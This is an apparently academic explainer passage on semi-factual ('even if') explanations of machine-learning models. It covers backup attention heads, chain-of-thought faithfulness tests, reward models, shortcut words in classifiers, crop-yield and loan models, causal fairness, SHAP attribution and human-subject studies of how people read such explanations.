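They prove that no measurement of individual heads in the intact model can always tell a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant head, since neither has any effect there. In GPT-2, their method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, rather than the name movers, their method's figure was 40%, no better than guessing. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

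The evidence beyond this task is weaker. Across 12 tests on other kinds of heads and other prompts, growth correlated positively with the amount of repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also works only after someone has found the first group.

A single attention head can contain joint causes too. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a head assigns three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values it would copy from them are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is therefore 1. Suppressing either of the first two tokens shifts all the weight to the other, because the weights must add up to 1, so the output is still 1. It falls to 0 only if both are suppressed.

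To save time, many researchers use gradients, which estimate the effect of a tiny change to each part, for all parts at once. Here the gradient is zero for both important tokens, because any weight that one loses goes to the other. Edin and colleagues therefore flatten the weights when they compute the gradient, for instance to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Some of the lost weight then goes to the third token, and the gradient becomes 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.08. Flattening approximates the effect of suppressing several tokens together. Combined with two other corrections, it gave the best results on a benchmark for locating circuits.

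Testing a model's components separately can miss much of their combined effect. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small models to reverse or sort sequences. Removing a group of early components together did 14 times the damage expected from removing each one separately.

If removing part of a model changes nothing even when its likely backups are frozen or removed, that is fairly good evidence that the model didn't use that part on the texts tested. The model may still use it on other texts. Rushing and Nanda note that some of GPT-2's backup name movers do the same job in ordinary text without any ablation.

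### Steps in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can test that text in much the same way. They can cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer, or insert a mistake and let the model continue. Lanham and colleagues used both tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). If the answer stays the same, one might conclude that the model didn't use the missing or altered step to reach it.

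But the model may have taken the answer from another step. Suppose a model is asked how many pens are in 12 boxes of 15. It writes that 12 × 15 = 180, checks that 10 × 15 + 2 × 15 = 180, and remarks that pens are useful. Changing the first result to 170 may leave the answer at 180 because the check supplies it. Changing the remark also leaves the answer at 180, but the remark contributes nothing to the answer, whereas either calculation can supply it.

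A researcher can separate the two cases by damaging the check before changing the step under test. The answer then depends on the first calculation, so changing that calculation changes the answer, while changing the remark still has no effect. The researcher also needs to test each step with the other steps intact. If the first step finds the number of pens and a later step multiplies it by the price, damaging the later step can spoil the answer whether or not the first step is right. The first step's effect then shows up only when the later step is intact.

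*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) introduces a True-Thinking Score, which measures how much each step affects the final answer. On common reasoning benchmarks, many steps had very little effect. These steps, which the paper calls decorative, were mixed in with "true-thinking" steps that did affect the answer. The researchers also used the score to shorten written reasoning, then trained models on the shortened versions, which made the models more efficient without reducing their accuracy. This is useful evidence because shortening removes many steps together, which guards against the problem of duplicates. It doesn't prove that the original model ignored those steps, since training may have taught the model to manage without them.

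The researchers describe the score as approximate, and it may miss some causal routes. They focused on mathematics, where one step usually follows strictly from another.

An unchanged answer has other possible explanations. The model may have been able to answer without writing out any steps, which one can check by asking for the answer alone. It may have corrected the inserted mistake without writing the correction down, in which case it did use the step. Or the answer may have become much less probable while remaining the most likely one, as when Mark's score fell without reaching the threshold. A more convincing test is to change a step so that it implies a different, plausible answer, and see whether the model gives that answer.

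### Edited responses and reward models

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model towards responses that people prefer. Of two responses to the same question, the one with the higher score is the reward model's preference. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes a method that edits responses to change broad attributes of quality. An edit that reverses the preference gives a counterfactual, and one that doesn't gives a semi-factual. The paper uses both kinds to explain single comparisons and to look for general patterns in which attributes a reward model scores highly.

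Suppose a reward model gives one response 3 points and another 1. Someone makes the first response less polite, and its score falls to 1.6. It still scores higher than the second, so "even if the response had been less polite, the model would have preferred it" is true. But the edit removed 1.4 points of its 2-point lead, and the same drop would have reversed any comparison with a lead of less than 1.4. The semi-factual therefore supports the claim that politeness didn't decide this comparison, but not the claim that politeness has no effect on the model's scores.

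The stronger claim would need evidence that the scores barely move across many responses and edits of different sizes. Each edit should also change only one thing, which is difficult with ordinary prose. For example, a less polite response may also be shorter, and the effects of those two changes on the score could cancel out. Failing to find an edit that reverses the preference doesn't prove the claim either, since the researchers acknowledge that their method can't guarantee finding one for every comparison.

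### Teaching a classifier what to ignore

Researchers can also use semi-factuals to train a model. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise positive film reviews from ten examples. The five positive ones all mention Paris and the five negative ones all mention Oslo. The classifier could get every example right using only the city, and then fail on new reviews.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, aim to make classifiers trained on few examples more accurate on texts unlike those examples. Their method uses rationales, the phrases that justify a label, such as "beautifully acted". It adds edited texts to the training data that keep the rationale and so should keep the label. Each added text is, in effect, a semi-factual: "even if the film had been set in Oslo, this review would have been positive." People also correct the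 model as it learns.

In the invented reviews, the city stops predicting the label only if one adds two sets of copies. The first set, positive reviews with Oslo in place of Paris, shows that a positive review can mention Oslo. But every review that mentions Paris is still positive, so Paris still predicts the label perfectly. The second set consists of the negative reviews with Paris in place of Oslo. With both sets added, there are 20 reviews, and each city appears in five positive and five negative ones.

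Later work tries to find the misleading words automatically. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) identifies likely "shortcut" words in texts where people have marked the rationales, then replaces the shortcuts with either random words or words of similar meaning. Random words vary the text more but may produce nonsense. Using similar words keeps the text natural, though part of the misleading clue may remain. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) instead uses counterfactual edits to address the same kind of false clue.

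An unchanged label on an edited review is weak evidence if such training included that edit. A better test uses reviews and cities that never appeared in training, and compares the classifier's scores as well as its labels. A classifier that passes may still rely on an actor's name or the length of the review, so each suspected shortcut needs a separate test.

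## Inert in the model or inert in the world

When a program that explains a yield-prediction model gives a farmer the explanation "even if you doubled your fertiliser use, your yield would not increase", it has usually checked only that the model's prediction would not increase. The farmer will take the explanation to be about the crop, but the yield could change when the prediction would not, and vice versa.

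### Three yield models

On the limed field from the earlier example, the yield is 2 + 0.03 × N tonnes for N kilograms of nitrogen, up to a cap of 8 tonnes. Suppose that every field in a district is like this, and that an adviser tests the soil for nitrogen each May, after the farmers have spread their fertiliser. Below the cap, the test result S and the yield Y follow

S = 30 + 0.6 × N, and
Y = 0.5 + 0.05 × S.

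A developer trains a model on records of both N and S. The soil test already carries all the information in the fertiliser record, so the model may end up as

prediction = 0.5 + 0.05 × S + 0 × N.

One farmer applied 60 kilograms, had a test result of 66 and harvested 3.8 tonnes, as the model predicted. Changing N to 120 in the record leaves the prediction at 3.8. But if the farmer had really applied 120 kilograms, the test result would have been 102 and the harvest 5.6 tonnes. A different model, 2 + 0.03 × N with no weight on the soil test, makes the same predictions for every farm in the district, but its prediction rises to 5.6 when N is changed to 120. Two equally accurate models can therefore support opposite "even if" statements about the same field.

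In a second district, nitrogen has no effect on yield. Farms with an irrigation pump harvest 6 tonnes and farms without one harvest 4. The wealthy farms own the pumps and buy 200 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, while the others buy 100. If the records list purchases but not pumps, the model 2 + 0.02 × N predicts every farm's yield correctly. But when a farmer without a pump doubles the nitrogen, the prediction rises to 6 tonnes and the harvest stays at 4. An article from Aarhus University describes the same mistake with good soil in place of wealth. It quotes the researcher Takashi Tanaka as saying that most machine learning models predict very well but that "agronomic decisions are about causation".

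The last model is a decision tree for the first district, trained on farms that applied between 0 and 150 kilograms. Its final branch covers every farm above 130 kilograms and predicts 6.2 tonnes, the average yield of the training farms in that range. A farmer who doubles 140 kilograms to 280 stays on that branch, so the prediction stays at 6.2 tonnes, although the harvest would reach 8 tonnes.

| Model | Nitrogen (kg per hectare) | Predicted yield (tonnes) | Real yield (tonnes) |
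|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the soil test | 60 → 120 | 3.8 → 3.8 | 3.8 → 5.6 |
| Relies on purchases | 100 → 200 | 4 → 6 | 4 → 4 |
| Decision tree | 140 → 280 | 6.2 → 6.2 | 6.2 → 8 |

The tree's flat line looks just like the plateau on the acid field, but it reflects only a lack of data. Random forests have the same limit because they average many trees. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, note that a forest's prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in its training data, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so it can never exceed the highest of those outcomes. A forest trained on past years therefore cannot forecast a record corn yield in Iowa, where yields have generally been rising. For 2015, the forest's typical error was slightly more than 10% larger than that of linear regression.

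The problem also arises in astronomy. In *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019), a random forest predicts the same radius for the planet TOI-163 b at any stellar temperature below 4,500 K, even outside the range of the training data.

Zhang and colleagues address this by fitting a regression first and using the forest to predict only what the regression misses, so the predicted trend can continue past the data. On the acid field, though, a rising line would wrongly predict a gain from doubling. Records of farms that applied at most 150 kilograms can't show what 280 would do unless someone assumes a shape for the curve. Aryal and Keane require the imagined case to be plausible in the data, which should rule out such semi-factuals if a program applies the requirement strictly.

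### Kenny and Huang's method

The model that relies on the soil test gives the right answer if the test result changes along with the nitrogen. Kenny and Huang's method, S-GEN, does this kind of updating. It treats an action as an intervention, infers the background conditions from the person's actual record and the structural causal model, and recomputes every feature that depends on the changed ones before it runs the classifier.

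Take the earlier applicant with an income of $60,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.30. Suppose that the bank computes

score = income in thousands − 50 × ratio,

and approves scores of at least 10. The applicant scores 60 − 15 = 45. If someone halves the income in the record and leaves the ratio alone, the score is 30 − 15 = 15, an approval. S-GEN instead keeps the debt payments at $18,000, so the ratio rises to 0.60 and the score is 30 − 30 = 0, a refusal.

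Changing the income alone describes a different applicant, whose debt payments are only $9,000. It would also suggest that this applicant could keep the loan with an income as low as $25,000, when the true minimum is just over $35,400.

The same steps raise the soil test to 102 and the prediction to 5.6 tonnes, which matches the harvest. They do not help with the other two yield models, because the causal model corrects only the inputs and those models err in the step from inputs to yield. Doubling a farm's purchases changes nothing else in its record, so the model that relies on purchases still predicts 6 tonnes.

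This matters little for loans, because the classifier's output is the bank's decision, but it matters a great deal in medicine. Kenny and Huang suggest telling patients that they would still be at low risk of a disease even if they halved the dose of a drug. Their tests on breast cancer data used a version of S-GEN without a causal model, and one of the permitted changes was starting hormone replacement therapy. The classifier may still rate a woman as low risk after that change, but this does not show that her risk would stay low if she started the therapy.

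### Gain on the Adult and COMPAS data

S-GEN looks for actions with a large gain, meaning that the person benefits and keeps the favourable decision. If x is the original record and θ′ the record after the causal model has updated it, then

gain = payoff(difference between x and θ′).

For someone with an approved mortgage who wants more time with family, working fewer hours has a positive gain and working more has a negative one. Somebody has to specify these directions for each person. Cost, the usual measure for counterfactual advice, counts only the change the person makes, while gain also counts the changes that follow from it.

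In the Adult data, which come from an American census, Kenny and Huang let people age by up to five years or work fewer hours. S-GEN's average gain was 0.055 before the causal model updated the other features and 0.063 afterwards, a statistically significant increase of about 15%. These numbers are distances between records, so they don't translate into hours or dollars. They also depend on what counts as a benefit, which here included higher values for age, education and marital status. The extra gain presumably came from education and marital status rising with age.

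COMPAS is a set of records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. S-GEN again achieved much more gain than two methods adapted from counterfactual advice. However, Kenny and Huang show the COMPAS gains only in a chart, and they claim a significant effect of the causal model only for Adult. On COMPAS, having more prior offences counted as a gain, though few defendants would consider it one.

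In the causal tests, S-GEN's suggestions also withstood small adversarial changes to the person's features 87% of the time, against 54% and 7.2% for the other two methods. Those methods look for the shortest way across the decision boundary, and Kenny and Huang stopped them just before they crossed it, so their lower gain is unsurprising. The results show that S-GEN searches well given a causal model, but not whether the causal model is right.

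### Nitrogen curves on two wheat fields

A model's nitrogen response curve is its predicted yield at every amount of nitrogen, with the other inputs fixed. In *Counterfactual Explanations of Neural Network-Generated Response Curves*, Morales and Sheppard look for the other inputs that change the curve's shape. They trained neural networks on three seasons of data from each of two winter wheat fields, A and B. Besides nitrogen, the inputs were the direction the slope faces, its steepness, an index of topographic position, the previous year's precipitation and two satellite radar readings.

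For each spot in a field, their program draws the curve and subtracts its lowest value, leaving only its shape. It then searches for the smallest set of other inputs that would change the shape by more than a chosen amount. An input's relevance is the share of spots where the program had to change it. On artificial data from a known equation, the program gave almost no relevance to an input that only moves the whole curve up or down, and ranked the others in the order the equation implies.

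Slope direction was the most relevant input on Field A, which is steep. On Field B, which is nearly level, topographic position was the most relevant, followed by steepness. Morales and Sheppard find this sensible because slopes facing north and east get less sun and hold snow longer, and steepness affects how much fertiliser runs off.

These findings are about the networks. At one spot on Field A, lowering a single radar reading was enough to change the network's curve. Morales and Sheppard explain that a low reading indicates dry soil, where extra nitrogen helps less. But editing the reading doesn't change the soil, so the result shows that the curve depends on the reading and only suggests that moisture matters to the crop.

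The previous year's precipitation had little relevance on either field, which Morales and Sheppard call counterintuitive. They suggest it moves the curve up or down without changing its shape. Alternatively, three seasons may contain too few different amounts of rain for the network to learn from. In that case, "Even if last year had been wetter, nitrogen would have had the same effect" could be true of the network for the same reason that the decision tree's line was flat.

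The networks' typical errors were about 12 bushels per acre on Field A and 7 on Field B, or roughly 0.8 and 0.5 tonnes per hectare. Those figures measure the accuracy of the predicted yields, not of the nitrogen response curves. Nobody can observe the curves, because each spot receives only one amount of nitrogen in a season. Learning whether the direction of a slope really alters the response would require trying several amounts of nitrogen on slopes that face different ways.

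### Skin colour and postcodes

Mertes and colleagues suggest the sentence "No matter what your skin color is, the decision would not change" for a fair lender, but it can also be true of a lender whose decisions depend heavily on skin colour.

In a hypothetical example, 100 Black and 100 white applicants to a bank have the same incomes. The bank's model does not use skin colour as an input. It approves everyone with a postcode in the north of the town and refuses everyone in the south. Postcode is a proxy for skin colour, because 80 of the Black applicants and 20 of the white ones live in the south, so the model approves 20% of the Black applicants and 80% of the white ones. The "even if" sentence about skin colour is still true of all 200 people, because skin colour is causally inert in the model.

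Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in 2017, called counterfactual fairness. A decision about a person with record x and group a is counterfactually fair if, for every other group a′ and every possible decision d,

P(D = d under do(group = a′) | x, a) = P(D = d under do(group = a) | x, a).

A decision is counterfactually fair if, given everything known about the person, belonging to another group would not have changed the chance of any decision. The calculation follows the same steps as Kenny and Huang's, with the group as the feature that changes. Suppose landlords in the north turned a Black applicant away because of her skin colour, so she rents in the south, and the bank refuses her a loan. Had she been white, she would have lived in the north and the bank would have approved the loan, so the refusal is not counterfactually fair. The same refusal is counterfactually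 fair for an applicant who moved south to be near a job and would have done so whatever her skin colour.

The verdict thus depends on a causal model of who lives where and why, and people may dispute that model. Some critics doubt that it makes sense to change a person's race while keeping the rest of their background fixed. The test can also miss opposing effects that cancel out. The woman in Halpern and Pass's example would have scored 80 as a man too, so the decision about her passes the test, even though the lender marks men down for reliability.

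Researchers can look for proxies without a causal model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. One attribution method gave importance to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it correlates with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method could expose a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive feature, but add that a simple correlation check can also find such proxies.

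### True to the model or true to the data

Many researchers would see that result as a flaw, because a feature the model doesn't use received credit. They disagree about how SHAP, the attribution method Aryal and Keane use, should fill in the features it has not yet revealed when it calculates the expected output. The interventional approach fills them in without regard to the revealed features, while the observational approach uses cases that share the revealed values.

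The model that relies on the soil test makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose that half the fields received 60 kilograms of nitrogen and half received 120, so the average prediction is 4.7 tonnes. On a field with 120 kilograms the prediction is 5.6, which leaves 0.9 tonnes to divide between the two features:

| Approach | Credit to fertiliser | Credit to soil test |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0.9 |
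| Observational | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In the observational calculation, whichever feature comes first reveals the other, so each feature gets all the credit when it comes first and none when it comes second.

Supporters of the interventional approach argue that a feature the model doesn't use should get no credit. Opponents reply that this approach runs the model on impossible cases, such as a field with 120 kilograms of nitrogen and a test result of 66. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates the objection with two correlated features, where many of the cases lie far from any training data and the model has to extrapolate. Changing one feature alone to produce a semi-factual carries the same risk.

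Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from the company LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by both approaches, and set up to ten features to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This favours being true to the model when an applicant wants the model to make a different decision. The test measured only how the model responded to edited inputs, not whether the applicants would have been more likely to repay.

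Their other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. The observational ranking found more of the 40 than the interventional one did. The trained model tends to use only one gene from a correlated group, so a biologist who trusted the interventional ranking could overlook a gene that matters. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) draws a similar distinction and recommends the interventional kind for debugging, where a developer needs to know whether a model uses weight or body mass index.

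But an explanation can be true to the data without being true to the world. In the simulation, the measured genes included every cause of the drug response except noise. In the district with the irrigation pumps, a model might use pumps and ignore fertiliser. With equal numbers of each kind of farm, the observational approach would give fertiliser half the credit for a high prediction because farms with pumps buy more of it, even though fertiliser affects neither the prediction nor the crop.

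### What a farmer needs in order to act

A farmer deciding how much nitrogen to buy needs to know how changing the amount would affect yield in their field, and an accurate yield model may not show this. Mieno, Tanaka and colleagues, in *Causal forest approach for site-specific input management via on-farm precision experimentation*, simulated farms where they knew the most profitable amount of nitrogen at each spot. In every scenario, a causal forest, which estimates the effect of nitrogen directly, came closer to those amounts than random forests and neural networks trained to predict yield.

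Trials that assign fertiliser at random give the best evidence, but ordinary farm records can sometimes support a causal claim. According to *Causal Machine Learning for Sustainable Agroecosystems* (Sitokonstantinou, Díaz Salas-Porras and colleagues, 2024), researchers using such records need data on the treatment, the outcome and anything that could influence both, and a causal graph that shows what affects what. In the district with the pumps, they would have to record which farms have a pump and find some that do but buy little fertiliser. *Evaluating Digital Agriculture Recommendations with Causal Inference* (2022) used this approach to assess advice on when to sow cotton. Fields sown on the recommended dates yielded 12% to 17% more, depending on the method of estimation, and the result passed four tests designed to expose mistaken assumptions. The result still depends on the graph including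 every important common cause.

The farmer also needs to know how reliable the claim is at the nitrogen rate it describes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture*, trained a model on wheat yields from Broadbalk. The spread of its errors grew from 0.60 tonnes per hectare with no nitrogen to 1.49 at 288 kilograms, so it was least reliable at the high rates that claims about doubling usually involve.

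Prices matter as well. In one of Wang and colleagues' field trials, an extra 123 kilograms of nitrogen added 0.36 tonnes of grain, a gain that was not statistically significant with four plots per treatment. Even if the gain was real, it was only 2.9 kilograms of grain per kilogram of nitrogen, too little to pay for the fertiliser at any of the eight price ratios they consider.

The farmer may also care about outcomes other than yield. Millers typically want wheat with 13% protein. In that season's five trials, the model's recommendation, which was fixed at sowing, made no significant difference to yield compared with standard practice, but protein was lower at every site, by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. "Even if you used less nitrogen, your yield would be the same" could be true of both the model and the field, and a farmer who acted on it could still grow a crop that the mill rejects.

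## What people conclude from "even if" explanations

A farmer who hears that doubling the nitrogen would not help may buy no extra nitrogen, use less of it, or conclude that it doesn't work at all. Only experiments with people can show which conclusion they tend to draw. There have been few such experiments, and the best known is about an injured runner.

### The runner and the painkillers

In *Semifactual “even if” thinking*, McCloy and Byrne (2002) asked 367 students in Dublin to imagine running the 400 metres at the Olympics. They sprain an ankle the day before the race and have to choose between two legal painkillers. The older drug can cause nausea and drowsiness, and nobody yet knows the side effects of the newer one. They take the older drug, feel nauseous and tired on the day of the race, and finish fourth, a tenth of a second behind the bronze medallist.

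The story had three endings. Some students read that other athletes had taken the newer drug without side effects, some read that it had given those athletes the same side effects, and some read nothing about it. A third of the students then completed a sentence beginning "if only", a third completed one beginning "even if", and a third completed neither. This made nine groups of about 40. Everyone then rated, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (the most important cause), how far the decision to take the older drug had led to the failure to win a medal.

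| Condition | Average causal rating |
|---|---|
| Completed "even if …" | 4.82 |
| Completed "if only …" | 5.23 |
| Completed neither | 5.67 |
| Read that the other drug had the same side effects | 4.26 |
| Read nothing about the other drug | 5.25 |
| Read that the other drug had no side effects | 6.23 |

The first three rows average over the endings, and the last three average over the sentences. "Even if" thoughts lowered the ratings by 0.85 points compared with the baseline of no such thoughts. The average rating with "if only" thoughts was slightly below the baseline, but neither that difference nor the gap between "if only" and "even if" was statistically reliable.

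People often describe the two kinds of thought as having opposite effects. McCloy and Byrne do so in the abstracts of both their paper and their earlier report, *Thinking about What Might Have Been*. Byrne (2016), in *Counterfactual Thought*, also describes opposite effects in the painkiller study, but is referring to the endings, where the description fits. Learning that the other drug was harmless raised the ratings by about a point, and learning that it was just as bad lowered them by about as much.

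The endings also more closely resemble an AI system's explanation of a decision. A student who reads that the other drug had the same side effects has in effect received a semi-factual about a named alternative, whereas a student who completes "even if" can write about anything. *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments* (Mandel, 2003) makes this point about the "if only" result. The sentence could be about the sprained ankle, but the rating was always about the choice of drug, so the lack of an effect is hard to interpret.

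The same problem affects the "even if" result. A student who writes "even if I hadn't sprained my ankle, I might have lost" is thinking about stronger opponents or bad luck, and may rate the drug lower for that reason. What such sentences are about can vary widely, as McCloy and Byrne's second experiment shows. 117 students completed sentences for people who had eaten something they were allergic to, such as one ingredient of an ice-cream sundae. When only one of the other two dishes was safe, 54% of the "even if" sentences were about the unsafe dish and 15% about the safe one, so most students who mentioned a particular dish chose one that would have changed nothing. But when both other dishes were safe, 41% of the sentences were about the actual meal or the allergy.

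Nobody seems to have compared "even if" thoughts with plain factual thoughts about other causes, which might lower causal ratings just as much. Mandel's own experiments suggest that this comparison is also needed. In the first, 192 students recalled a personal conflict and thought either about what someone could have done differently or about what that person had actually done. They then rated how far the person had caused the conflict, could have prevented it, had control over it and was to blame. Overall, the ratings did not differ reliably between the two groups, but for conflicts less than about a month old, the factual thoughts led to higher ratings. Two further experiments also found no reliable difference in causal judgements.

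### Were the lower ratings correct?

A lower causal rating is an improvement only if the higher one was too high. In the painkiller story, whether it was too high depends on how the students understood the question.

If the other drug had the same side effects, choosing it would presumably not have won the medal. Someone who takes the question to be whether the decision made a difference should therefore give a rating close to 1. But the older drug did make the runner sick and tired, and the runner missed a medal by a tenth of a second. Someone who takes the question to be whether the drug slowed the runner down should give a high rating whatever the other drug would have done. (This is pre-emption, with the newer drug as the backup cause.)

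The students' average rating of 4.26 is close to the middle of the scale. Some may have answered the first question and others the second, or most may have compromised between the two. The study could have asked students to rate separately whether the drug slowed the runner and whether the other drug would have been better. Their answers would have shown whether learning about the other drug corrected a belief about the decision or created a false belief about the drug.

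The 0.85-point drop after "even if" thoughts is more worrying. The students who completed those sentences had read the same stories as everyone else, so they had no new evidence about either drug. Their judgement changed because of what they had just been thinking about.

People sometimes distinguish the cause of an outcome from the things that would have changed it. Byrne describes a story in which a drunk driver swerves across the road and hits Mr Jones, who is driving home by an unusual route. People name the drunk driver as the cause, but when they imagine how the accident could have been avoided, they tend to change Mr Jones's route. Hearers may therefore accept that doubling the fertiliser would change nothing without ruling out fertiliser as a cause. The painkiller study shows that their ratings are likely to fall, but not how many people would rule it out entirely.

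### The mental-model account

McCloy and Byrne explain the lower ratings by the possibilities that people keep in mind. On their account, someone who hears a counterfactual or a semi-factual about the past thinks of two situations, the actual one and the imagined one:

| | "If only he had jumped, he would have caught the ball" | "Even if he had jumped, he would not have caught the ball" |
|---|---|---|
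| Actual situation | No jump, no catch | No jump, no catch |
| Imagined situation | Jump, catch | Jump, no catch |

In the middle column, the catch happens only with the jump, so jumping looks like a cause of catching. In the last column, there is no catch with or without the jump, so jumping looks irrelevant.

Experiments on reasoning support the idea that people think of both situations. When told "if A, then C" and that A is false, many people commit the well-known fallacy of concluding that C is false too. *A compositional semantics for ‘Even if’ conditionals* describes a 2008 experiment by Moreno-Ríos and colleagues in which most participants accepted this inference for "if" but rejected it for "even if". This makes sense if "even if" had already made them think of a situation in which A is false and C is true.

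For the farmer, the two situations are 120 and 240 kilograms of nitrogen, both with a yield of 5 tonnes. The pair is the same on the acid field and on the neighbour's field, where no amount of nitrogen has any effect. Neither situation involves 60 kilograms, so a farmer who reasons only from this pair has no information about halving. It is not obvious whether the farmer would notice this gap or assume the yield would still be 5 tonnes. The account predicts that nitrogen will seem less important, but not how far the farmer will extend that judgement.

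Handley and Feeney (2008), in *Semifactual*, accept that Byrne's account fits the data on reasoning, but raise the related objection that it does not explain how people arrive at these representations. Their alternative builds on the suppositional theory of conditionals, which holds that people judge an "if" sentence by supposing that the first part is true and asking how likely the second part then is. In the farm example, the farmer would suppose a particular amount of fertiliser and use everything else they know to estimate the yield. The estimate for 60 kilograms would then depend on what the farmer already believes about crops, so an experienced farmer might avoid a mistake that a newcomer would make.

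Butterfill (2008), in *Review of The Rational Imagination by Ruth Byrne*, objects more broadly that Byrne's models can explain reasoning about causes and counterfactuals only if causal claims, counterfactuals and ordinary "if" sentences all mean the same thing. The farm with clover between the rows shows that their meanings can differ. The yield would have been 5 tonnes with or without fertiliser, but the fertiliser still fed the crop. Someone who thinks only of those two situations can't represent the difference between a cause with a backup and something that plays no part.

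### Learning which features matter

The painkiller study had no correct answer to score people against. With an invented AI system, researchers can write the rules themselves and check whether people learn them. Mertes and colleagues did this in 2022 to test alterfactuals, which change only irrelevant features, as far as they will go. They recruited 113 people online and told them about an AI that detects forged historical documents. It followed these rules, which the participants did not see:

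- A document of 50 words or fewer is forged.
- A document of 51 to 150 words is forged if its parchment is light or medium in colour.
- Every other document is authentic.

The number of words can therefore always matter, the colour of the parchment matters only for documents of a certain length, and the year never matters. In one example, a document has 40 words on dark parchment and dates from 150 BC. The counterfactual changes the number of words to 51, which would make the document authentic. The alterfactual changes the parchment to light and the year to AD 200, and the document would still be forged.

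One group of participants saw alterfactuals, one saw counterfactuals, one saw both and one saw neither. They first predicted the AI's decision on eight documents, earning 50 cents per correct answer, and then rated how much they agreed that each feature was relevant.

The alterfactual group understood relevance better than any other group, by 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations, a large effect. Nearly all of the advantage came from the colour of the parchment. The groups did not differ reliably in how well they predicted the AI's decisions. People who saw both kinds of explanation did no better than those who saw none, perhaps because there was too much to take in.

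Colour has no causal effect for the 40-word document at any value, but it does for some other documents, so these ratings come closer than any other result to showing whether people assume that a feature that doesn't matter for one document doesn't matter for any. Anyone who made that assumption would have rated colour irrelevant. If the correct answer was "relevant", the alterfactual group mostly avoided the mistake, but Mertes and colleagues do not state which answer they counted as correct for a feature that matters only sometimes. Their participants had also seen explanations for about 14 documents and could notice that the alterfactuals changed the colour for some and not for others, whereas a bank customer or a farmer usually gets only one explanation.

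The comparison with the group that saw no explanations is also weaker than it looks, because Mertes and colleagues moved anyone who never pressed the button to see an explanation into that group. The reported statistics imply that only 45 people remained in the three other groups combined, against 68 in the group without explanations. The people who remained may simply have been more careful. This problem affects the comparison between alterfactuals and counterfactuals less, because everyone in those two groups opened at least one explanation.

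In 2024, Mertes and colleagues ran a similar study with 131 young adults and a real image classifier, the one that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers. This time the result was the other way round:

| | Forged documents (2022) | Boots and sneakers (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding which features matter | Better with alterfactuals | No reliable difference |
| Predicting the AI's decisions | No reliable difference | Better with alterfactuals |

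Mertes and colleagues suggest that people already knew what distinguishes a boot from a sneaker, since even the group without explanations did well on the questions about features. The choice of features may matter as much, because the 2022 advantage came from a feature that matters only sometimes and the 2024 questions included no such feature. They covered two features that the researchers considered relevant (the presence of a shaft and of a raised heel) and two they considered irrelevant (the width of the shaft and the shoe's colour and pattern). Nobody knows for certain which features the network uses, so the researchers were partly guessing which ones were relevant.

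The better predictions in the 2024 study may not show better understanding either. The classifier misclassified four of the eight images, and participants had to predict its mistakes. But the program is trained to make alterfactuals that look like the class the classifier chose. If the classifier labels a boot as a sneaker, the alterfactual should look rather like a sneaker, and a participant could predict the classifier's answer correctly just by naming the shoe in the altered picture. The same strategy would give the wrong answer with counterfactuals, which should look like the opposite class.

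Neither study included semi-factuals. Mertes and colleagues expect people to confuse them with alterfactuals, since both show a changed input with an unchanged decision, and they recommend testing the two against each other. If people do confuse them, someone given a semi-factual about a feature that changed the score a lot may think the feature has no effect.

### Which explanations people find useful

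The studies that do use semi-factuals from AI systems measure something else. Kenny and Huang showed 15 people six loan applications, three approved and three refused, each with a semi-factual and a counterfactual. The participants rated how useful each explanation was from 1 to 5, and decided for themselves what "useful" meant. These were the averages:

| Decision | Semi-factual | Counterfactual |
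|---|---|---|
| Loan approved | 3.60 | 2.33 |
| Loan refused | 2.60 | 4.53 |

One would expect this pattern from people who want to know what to do next. After a refusal, the counterfactual describes a way to get the loan. After an approval, the counterfactual describes a way to lose the loan, such as working 12 fewer hours a week, while the semi-factual describes a better deal the customer could still get.

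People can find an explanation more useful even when it reveals less about causes. For approved loans, they rated the counterfactual as less useful than the semi-factual, although a true counterfactual about one feature proves more about causes. Kenny and Huang acknowledge that they measured only perceived usefulness and had not shown that anyone benefited from the explanations.

Aryal and Keane adapted this design in 2026 for two studies, again with 15 people each. Each person saw 32 loan applications, half approved and half refused, and chose the more useful of two explanations for each. In the first study, one explanation was a bare semi-factual and the other also named a hidden feature, such as a fair credit rating that would have made a $65,000 loan possible too. People chose the explanation with the hidden feature 69% of the time for approved loans and 80% of the time for refused ones.

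In the second study, people chose between two explanations, neither of which named a hidden feature. One made a larger change to the key feature and came from a case where that feature's contribution fell more steadily. People chose it 69% of the time for approved loans and 81% for refused ones. Aryal and Keane suggest that people may sense that another factor is involved even when it isn't mentioned. A simpler explanation is that people find a larger change more impressive. Since the larger change and the steadier fall always occurred together, the study can't separate their effects.

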